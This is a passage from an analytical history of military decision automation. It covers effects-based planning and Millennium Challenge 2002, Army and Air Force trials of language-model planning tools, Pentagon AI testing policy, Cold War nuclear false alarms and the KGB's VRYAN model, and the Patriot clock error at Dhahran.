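General William Westmoreland had called McNamara's barrier "highly theoretical", but he became enthusiastic about automated war once he was Army chief of staff. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes his prediction in a 1969 speech that commanders would be "continually aware of the entire battlefield panorama". Reynolds traces the same hope through a billion-dollar Pentagon AI programme in the 1980s and the Army's Future Combat System, which was supposed to let soldiers "see first, understand first, act first". The research organisation RAND later judged the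 Future Combat System largely a failure. Among its problems was software that struggled to combine data into a single picture of the battlefield.

Operational Net Assessment rested on similar ideas. US Joint Forces Command, which developed methods for all the services, wanted analysts to build a database covering an enemy country's leaders, armed forces, economy, society, information networks and infrastructure, and how each depended on the others. A commander could then work out which parts to attack or pressure to make the enemy behave in a chosen way. This assumes that a staff with enough data can predict how an opponent will react, which is a much bolder claim than that a sensor can find a truck.

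The command tried the method in Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise in July and August 2002. About 13,500 people took part, some with real troops and ships and others in a computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the commander of "Red", a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

When the American side, "Blue", issued an ultimatum, Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He avoided the radio, which Blue could intercept, and by his own account sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft with light signals. A mass of missiles and small boats overwhelmed the fleet's simulated defences and sank 16 or 19 ships, depending on the account, including an aircraft carrier. Blue's staff had not expected the attack, although they had the database.

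General William Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, had the ships refloated because thousands of real troops were waiting for their part in the exercise. Restarting a war game after an early disaster is ordinary practice. The controllers' later orders are harder to defend. Van Riper said that they made him expose his air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade him to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command of Red when he found that his own staff were taking instructions from the controllers.

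Joint Forces Command denied at the time that it had rigged the exercise. In its final report, which was not public for years, it conceded that the controllers had eventually restricted Red so heavily that the end state was "scripted" and a Blue victory certain. The results after the restart therefore could not show that Operational Net Assessment worked.

The first attack is also ambiguous evidence against the system. Defenders of the exercise say that the simulation put the fleet closer to the coast than a real commander would have. Others claim that the software let motorcycle couriers deliver messages instantly and small boats carry missiles too heavy for them, though these claims have no clear documentary source. If the simulation was unfair to the ships, the number sunk means little. But the system was meant to predict an opponent's actions, and in its most prominent test it still failed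 to predict that a cornered opponent might attack first.

Joint Forces Command went on promoting Operational Net Assessment and in 2004 published a pamphlet on its place in doctrine. In a memorandum of 14 August 2008, a later commander, General James Mattis, told the command to stop using, sponsoring or exporting the terms and concepts of "effects-based operations", the doctrine to which the method belonged. He wrote that the doctrine "assumes a level of unachievable predictability". Mattis still allowed such analysis for targeting closed systems, where planners can measure the effects. That exception is reasonable, because a system such as a power grid does not decide how to respond to an attack.

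Mattis wrote his memorandum six years after Millennium Challenge and based his argument mainly on real wars, including Israel's disappointing campaign against Hezbollah in 2006. The exercise may have changed very few minds in the command that ran it.

### Language models in Army staff work

For several years the US Army has been testing language models on some of the planning work that Operational Net Assessment was meant to improve. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long classified war game at the Army War College in May 2025. The players used Donovan, a planning assistant that its maker, Scale AI, advertised as putting "advanced warfighting capabilities in the hands of warfighters".

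Donovan did badly at routine staff tasks. When players asked how long a unit would take to move, it guessed an answer from its data instead of calculating one. It could not reason reliably about geography, which made its movement tables worse, and it lost track of earlier exchanges unless the user managed its memory. The players found all this within a week. In an unusual variation on the older cases, this good test led to no improvement because the contract that paid for the software had no money for further development.

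Two smaller exercises followed in July. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that on 18 July a team in a course for theatre army staff officers asked Donovan for a plan early in a game set in the Pacific. The version they used ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it for half an hour before they noticed, a delay that nearly made them lose the game. Even after they noticed, one member deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

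In the other exercise, on 1 July, students drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They never considered Taiwan, and Donovan did not prompt them to. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent in their data. One omission is weak evidence for that. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the students, who presumably can reason about new situations, missed it too. The Pacific game is the more useful result because it shows a specific error passing through a specific team. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report no error rates, and one team's error is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

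GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and was already old when the War College used it. Current models can calculate a movement table by writing and running code, so the arithmetic failure applies to Donovan in 2025, not to language models in general. It remains a problem for any headquarters whose classified network has an older model or lacks the tools to run code. With a better model, the officer who trusted the plan because it came from a machine would have had fewer mistakes to miss, but also more reason to stop checking for them.

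The War College has since obtained a much more favorable result. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes an test in which four newer models took the college's oral examination in February and March 2026. Faculty panels asked the questions they ask senior officers, followed up as they liked, and graded the answers on the same scale. The college gave the models none of its course materials.

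| Model | Average grade (maximum 4.33) | Letter | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 13 |

All four models passed on their combined grades. Students face a slightly stricter standard of at least a B in every category, which ChatGPT would have missed because its lowest score was a B minus. Only eight examiners took part, and all knew they were questioning a machine. Boyce and colleagues calculate that Claude's lead was statistically significant, but their test assumes independent samples, and several of each model's scores came from the same sessions. The models also made plain errors. ChatGPT described a superseded acquisition process as current and cited course material it had never seen, and Gemini gave the wrong name for the joint forces' operating concept.

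The examination shows that language models can now discuss strategy at a senior officer's level. It has little bearing on the July result, because discussing deterrence with a professor is a different task from producing a plan that fits the available fuel and trucks. Nobody has published a rerun of the War College's staff games with the 2026 models, which would be the obvious next test.

Some units have decided for themselves which tasks to give AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Colonel Ryan Bell's Army brigade trained language models on doctrine and gave each staff section its own assistant for an exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. Bell found them useful in several ways but did not use them to develop courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff offers its commander, because in his view they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". That may or may not be true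 of the latest models, but it is the right kind of judgment about capability because it concerns a specific task and comes from trying the models. A more enthusiastic account in Small Wars Journal (2026) credits AI with speeding up a staff-college war game in November 2025.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has gone further in measuring results. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments in which software developers watch military crews at work, build AI tools for one part of the job and compare performance. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* says the first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. Six companies and one military team built tools for each of the next two sprints and for a larger experiment, MASH, in May 2026.

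| | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) | MASH (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a weapon for an identified target | Draw up courses of action | Identify possible actions, choose weapons and draw up plans, in sequence |
| People without AI | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes per task, by one captain's account |
| With AI | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute | Five or six tasks in about the same time |
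| Quality | Accuracy "on par" with people | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% | Analysis still under way when reported |
| AI models used | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The gain in speed is real and very large. Quality is harder to judge, and accounts of DASH 2 differ. The Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the machines matched human accuracy and produced 30 times as many options. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part, told a reporter that the machine had produced ten options to the crew's three, but that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a tool that could choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

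Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is more than any crew can check at that pace. The Department of War also mentions a tool whose recommendations were 70% valid. It says one adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%, but that figure is a forecast. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, somebody would have to find the 1,800 bad ones.

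The DASH 3 figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, an Air Force public-affairs writer. The crews' plans were valid less than half the time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave most of the caveats to the figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the 97% score had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use.

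That 97% is also the best tool's score, compared with the crews' typical performance. The Air Force gave no scores for the other tools. A buyer would want to know how the median tool and the best crew did.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people entered events such as airfield closures by hand. The published failure from DASH 2 involved weather, and a high score in a trial with so little of it is poor evidence that anyone has fixed the problem. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

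Whether a plan is "valid" is a matter of judgement. When a program labels a vehicle as a tank, somebody can go and look. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that a plan offers no such check, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on bad reasoning. He concludes that commanders should ask whether the whole team of people and machines adapts well to its surroundings, and worry less about the reliability of the model alone. He has a point about predicting an enemy's intentions, which is where Operational Net Assessment failed. But much of a plan can be checked, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target. Testers could publish error rates for fuel, range, weapons and timing without settling what makes a plan wise.

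MASH made errors matter more by joining three tools, each working on the output of the one before. If each tool is right 90% of the time, errors are independent and no later step catches an earlier mistake, the whole chain is right 0.9³, or about 73%, of the time. At 97% per tool, it is right about 91% of the time. The real figures may be better because crews were there to catch mistakes, but the error rate that matters is that of the whole chain.

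In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the first trends resembled the earlier successes, and he spoke of speed and the number of options. The captain's fivefold gain is relative to his own team's performance a week earlier, so it includes the effect of a week's practice. The tools also changed during that week. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes developers sitting behind the crews and altering the software in response to their comments. This is an excellent way to build software, but it makes the software's effect hard to measure.

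Because the Air Force has not named the models used in DASH, nobody outside it can tell which results no longer hold for newer ones. Newer models may well not make the errors seen in summer 2025. The best way to find out would be to run the same problems again, with weather included, on whatever the Air Force now proposes to field.

### Who tests military AI now

The Donovan episode is a good argument for fielding new models faster. In July 2025 officers were planning with a 14-month-old model whose faults their colleagues had already reported, while better models were on sale to the public. Wilcox and Pfaff add that vendors struggle to get any useful feedback from military users. A slow approval process can leave soldiers with a carefully vetted tool that everyone knows is out of date.

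In response, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a deadline of 30 days after release for the department to adopt the most advanced models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. They think much of this removal of barriers was overdue, and they accept that the old practice of testing a system once and then using it for years cannot work for models that change constantly.

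They object that nothing has replaced it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and again gave departments about a month to deploy new models. One of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum names no office to provide that evidence and provides no money for the work. The number of companies cleared to supply advanced models to the most highly classified networks had risen from one to eight on 1 May.

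Kane and Chaudhry support their case with high rates of invented answers from a 2025 benchmark, but these are weak evidence about the models now reaching those networks. Their better argument is that if nobody has identified where a model fails, its operators will find out for themselves and may stop using it altogether, even for the things it does well. Rushing models into use could therefore leave them unused, which is the problem the 30-day rule is supposed to fix.

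To test its strategy, the department set July 2026 as the deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. These were supposed to show that the new approach produced working systems and not only faster paperwork. The department missed the deadline, and by mid-August it had made no statement about the projects' status. The projects have not necessarily failed, but the department was pressing ahead with the 30-day rule without the evidence it had planned to gather.

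Some useful testing can be done in thirty days. The DASH sprints last two weeks, and DASH 2 exposed the infrared error in that time, although General Claude said that two weeks left too little time to build in checks. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint in which software scored each run as it happened, with the aim of moving successful tools to classified networks. The article makes a sensible case for this method of buying software but gives no speed or error figures. A permanent team with enough staff, a fixed set of problems and a clear right to report bad news could test every new model within the month.

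Such a team would fit most naturally in the office that Congress created in 1983 and that Krings led during the Sergeant York trials. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that had audited Patriot's record under an earlier name, examined the consequences in the first half of 2026. It warned that after the cuts weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

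The office had received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of the programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. Most of these are not AI projects, and the services still run their own tests on programmes the office does not oversee. Planning software such as Donovan is less subject to independent scrutiny, because the "realistic conditions" standard in Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not to programs that draft plans for a staff.

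## False alarms and a computer forecast of nuclear war

Nobody can test a nuclear attack warning system under fully realistic conditions. Engineers can feed it simulated missiles, but much of what outsiders know about its behavior comes from false alarms. American and Soviet systems produced four well-known false alarms between 1960 and 1983. Each time, people decided that the system was wrong, and nobody launched a missile. In the same period the KGB, the Soviet security service, used a computer program to estimate when the United States might be tempted to attack, and that estimate was much harder to check.

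### The moon over Greenland, 1960

After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, the US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, three radar stations to watch for missiles coming over the Arctic. The Air Force wanted the stations to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*. The Pentagon then capped the budget. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, opened in early October 1960 with four search radars but without the tracking radar that would have helped reject false alarms. Builders started work on that radar only that month.

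On 5 October the rising moon came into view of the Thule radar. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from an object at the edge of Thule's range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, returns in roughly three hundredths of a second, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the computer presumably matched the late echo to a recent pulse and placed the moon within range. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a secret official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that the system mistook the echoes for a possible missile threat. However, the system predicted no points of impact, and NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Engineers later added better filters.

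The official history names nobody and does not record how long the decision took. Popular accounts add details. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes a warning of a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a colonel inside Cheyenne Mountain watches nearly 1,000 missiles approach, although NORAD did not move into the mountain until 1966. Many versions credit Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, with asking where Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York, which would have been a good reason to doubt an attack, but Wainstein and colleagues do not mention the question.

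The rising moon caused the false alarm at Thule during what was in effect a trial period, when the Air Force had not yet delegated much to the station. The Air Force did not declare it fit for manual operation until 31 December 1960, or for automatic operation until 30 January 1961.

### Test data on the live screens, 1979

By 1979 the United States had satellites that detected the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch and ground radars that detected the missile itself some minutes later. NORAD combined the data from both and sent its assessment to Strategic Air Command, to the Pentagon's command centre and to a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all three, so officers there could check NORAD's assessment against it.

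Duty officers had plenty of practice at evaluating warnings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that they held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, besides 3,703 routine ones. None of the 147 concerned a real attack, which is the most extreme form of the low-base-rate problem. Four cases went to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. The highest-level conference, which includes the President, had never met.

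On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The missiles came from a simulated world war, which, according to the US Space Force, was meant to test new warning software on an off-line backup system. The simulated launches somehow reached the live displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion to say, as most accounts do, that somebody loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

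NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within 60 seconds, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. These times come from Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter, which is attached to Odom's White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps measured to a later point.

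In those six minutes, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that bomber crews went to their planes. But Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Brown had an interest in reassuring the President, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records.

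The most famous story about that alarm is also doubtful. Robert Gates, who later became Defense Secretary, published it in 1996 after hearing it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In his account, an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, called again to say 2,200, and called a third time to cancel the alarm, one minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. But the November alarm came at about 10:50 in the morning, Washington time, and three calls would have been hard to fit into six minutes. The hour and the number 2,200 seem to match the alarm of 3 June 1980 better, so Gates or Brzezinski may have merged the two alarms.

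Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, and officials had refused for lack of money. Afterwards Brown banned anyone from connecting a test computer to the live system without warning. Officials then pushed through approvals for a separate test facility in under two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the Air Force opened it in September 1980.

### A 46-cent chip, 1980

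NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to confirm that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody called a conference.

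The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research site run by Pavel Podvig, reconstructs it from declassified records that differ on some details.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
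| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The screen has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | The same screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first conference; a minute later NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 2:49 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
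| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that staff at all the command posts had disbelieved the screens within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed between posts. The staff at NORAD were best placed to spot the fault, but they could not see what their own computer was sending. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown listed this as one of three causes, along with the chip and the weak error checks that let its output through. He told Carter that fixing any one of them beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alarm.

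NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missiles reappeared. Officers kept this alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Strategic Air Command still sent its crews to start their engines, although the first false alarm had shown three days earlier that the missile numbers could be wrong.

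The duty officer's instructions told him to alert the crews on any indication of attack, so a number on a screen was enough for them to start the bombers' engines. Under the new instructions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' reports before alerting the crews in most conditions. Engineers also removed the missile counts from the routine message, installed an alarm that sounded at NORAD whenever a real warning went out, and added a stronger error-detecting code.

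Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognized the false data and prevented anything irrevocable. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces is less reassuring. NORAD knew within three minutes that its sensors had detected nothing, yet the alert continued for half an hour because the officers kept following their checklists. Both readings fit the record. Boarding a bomber does little harm and is reversible, so a commander can reasonably order it on weak evidence. The officers' slowness to stop a procedure they no longer believed in would matter far more with a missile launch, which does great harm and can't be reversed.

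### Oko and Stanislav Petrov, 1983

The Soviet Union had less warning time. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a partly declassified report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. The satellites of the Oko ("eye") system, which could detect the launches, raised this to about 30 minutes, but they did not cover all the American missile fields until 1983. If Oko reported a launch, its operators might have to wait about a quarter of an hour before the radars could confirm it.

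Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. In interviews many years later, he said he had decided within minutes but was never certain, and put the odds at about even. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust such a new system. Operators watching for the missiles had also told him they saw none. The radars later showed nothing, confirming the false alarm. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds, and engineers reportedly changed the software and added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit.

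There is good general evidence that the Soviet military put Oko on duty before it was reliable. Podvig found in earlier research that only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days, yet the military put the system on combat duty in 1982. Its designers also knew that sunlit clouds were a problem. They chose orbits from which the satellites would see a rising missile against black space, because the sensors could not reliably pick one out against the Earth.

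It is less clear who knew about the specific fault. No public document shows that commanders expected that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Petrov's remarks that the system was immature date from after he became known for distrusting it.

Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it, and he could not launch missiles himself. Some later retellings enlarge his role by saying he refused to press the button. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that probably no more than three Soviet political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The alarm became public only in the 1990s, through the memoirs of General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, and most of the later detail comes from Petrov himself. A full written log would help to check his account, but Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep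 one that night.

His report may still have mattered a great deal. The board estimated that Soviet leaders would have had ten minutes at most to decide how to respond to an attack, and the General Secretary, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have waited for radar to confirm the attack if Petrov had reported that the missiles were real.

### VRYAN, the KGB's forecast

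The KGB's computer model VRYAN estimated a risk, whereas Oko reported events. The KGB developed the model, whose name is a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", in the mid-1970s. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* gives 1979 as the year it went into use. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that without such a model it could no longer assess the Soviet-American balance of power.

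The model's database held 40,000 weighted items, which reportedly represented the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data with the help of economists and military specialists, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program turned the data into one score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. The KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo every month.

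| Soviet score (United States = 100) | How the KGB read it |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior; the leaders would hear that the country's security could not be guaranteed |

The score measured strength rather than intentions, so the model could never test the analysts' starting assumption that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior. Even a correct estimate of Soviet vulnerability could therefore support a false belief about what Washington planned to do. The model's estimate may have been roughly right. American intelligence ran its own simulations and concluded that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives.

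The choice of inputs is also hard to defend. Labour and raw materials mattered in a six-year war, but they have little to do with whether a president would order a nuclear strike that would be over within hours. And since no country had ever launched a nuclear first strike against another nuclear power, the KGB had no cases from which to learn whether the danger line belonged at 40 or 20, or whether there was one.

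### From a score to a war scare

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was actively preparing for war. He made watching for signs of a coming nuclear attack the KGB's top intelligence priority. A new unit pleaded for more time to write instructions for officers abroad but was given only until November, and some of those officers thought the rushed instructions were poorly conceived. The wider effort to collect these signs is usually called RYAN.

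The model and the collection programme could reinforce each other. A falling score gave the KGB a reason to look harder for war preparations, and officers abroad had orders to find them. Moscow's hopes and fears could influence these officers' reports in a way that a commander's could not influence a radar's readings. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues passed on alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them.

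Soviet allies were under pressure too. The Czechoslovak interior minister told the country's Politburo that an American surprise attack would come sooner or later, and his government ordered its intelligence officers to collect data in five fields, from politics to civil defence. The Soviet navy required submarines under repair to be ready to fire within 48 hours instead of eight days. In November 1983, during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. American officers noticed unusual activity and did nothing in response. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board judged that they had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

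It is uncertain how far VRYAN caused any of this. The board suspected that a computer model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The National Security Archive describes a Western article on Soviet military thought that mentions a computerised Soviet method of comparing the world's forces, with supposedly "highly objective, empirically provable" results. But the board wrote that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear". It found no contingency plans based on the scores, and no link between the model and military operations. The report contains a claim that the Soviet Union would strike first within weeks of its score falling below 40, but the censors removed the passage that introduces the claim, so outside readers cannot judge its source.

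The historian Simon Miles went further in 2020, arguing from Soviet-bloc archives that the RYAN programme was still taking shape in late 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent attack. Another historian, Mark Kramer, found no mention of Able Archer in the Politburo records he examined. The CIA (1997) took a middle position, concluding that the Soviet alert reflected genuine fear more than propaganda. Fear of the United States had many other sources, including Reagan's military build-up and the new Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these missiles could reach Moscow in about eight minutes, although their actual range was too short.

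The evidence suggests that the KGB's leaders took the model seriously enough to staff it heavily and report its results, which agreed with what Andropov already believed. There is no good evidence that the Politburo delegated any decision to the model.

### Why the alarms were easier to correct

Other people can immediately check a report of 200 missiles. If it is true, satellites should detect hot exhausts, radars should detect objects, and explosions should follow within half an hour. In 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon received contradicting evidence over lines that bypassed the faulty equipment. Petrov had less evidence and had to judge for himself, but radar could still show that same night whether he was right.

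VRYAN's score was not tied to a date, so the absence of an attack could not disprove it. In 1984 the model put the Soviet Union at 45, well below its own safe level of 60, and the United States did not attack. A believer could still say that the danger was real and that Soviet vigilance had deterred the Americans. The KGB's specialists on the United States had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, but they accepted the model's central assumption that a much stronger America might strike. NORAD corrected its worst faults within months, whereas RYAN reportedly continued for ten years, until 1991.

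Forecasts made without a computer can go wrong in the same way. In 1984 American intelligence twice told the White House that it believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this far too confident and blamed analysts for explaining away contrary facts. It recommended that analysts give policymakers several possible explanations, each with a rough probability and an estimate of the harm if policymakers wrongly rejected it. The KGB could have treated VRYAN's result as one of several possible explanations of American behaviour.

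### What near misses cannot show

The list of known false alarms is incomplete, especially for the Soviet Union, where records are scarcer. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers and communications equipment, and its staff could only estimate that they occurred two or three times a year. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

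A more basic problem is that people can study only the alarms they survived. Even if each serious false alarm had a one-in-two chance of leading to a nuclear launch, four independent alarms would all end safely about 6% of the time, so four safe endings rule out only a very high risk. The evidence is weaker still because, if one of the alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be no historians to record it. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that the same American alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

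Within a minute of the false alarm in November 1979, working satellites and radars showed that there was no attack. In September 1983, the first check on Oko's report was the judgement of one officer, who thought five missiles were too few for a real attack.

The record also contains many false alarms that people rejected but no real attack that they had to recognise, so it cannot be used to judge whether they would miss one. After the June 1980 alarms, Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

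## Accident investigations: Patriot in 1991 and 2003, and USS Vincennes in 1988

The officers who handled the nuclear false alarms had to reject attacks that were not happening, but on 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, missed a real one. Its computer looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong place, and the Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Investigators traced that failure to a rounding error. Patriot's two fatal shootdowns in 2003 and the cruiser USS Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988 were harder to investigate because investigators also had to explain what people had believed.

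### A third of a second at Dhahran

When Patriot's radar picks up an object that may be a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be a moment later and searches a small window around that point. If nothing appears in the window, the computer does not track the object. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on, then multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds.

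Binary numbers cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third. The expansion runs 0.000110011001100… for ever, and Patriot's computer, which stored numbers in 24 bits, cut it off. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, so

clock error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. The computer subtracted one time reading from another, so an error shared by every reading would mostly have cancelled out. Presumably, then, some parts of the program converted the time more precisely than others. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to this time calculation, which became less accurate the longer the computer ran. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

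| Continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the search window | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres | 20% |
| 20 hours | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres | 50% |
| 100 hours | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres | 250% |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud at a shift of 50% or more. Its designers had expected crews in Europe to use it against aircraft and move it often, so they did not expect it to run for long without a break. At Dhahran, the crew left the system on because a Scud might arrive at any hour.

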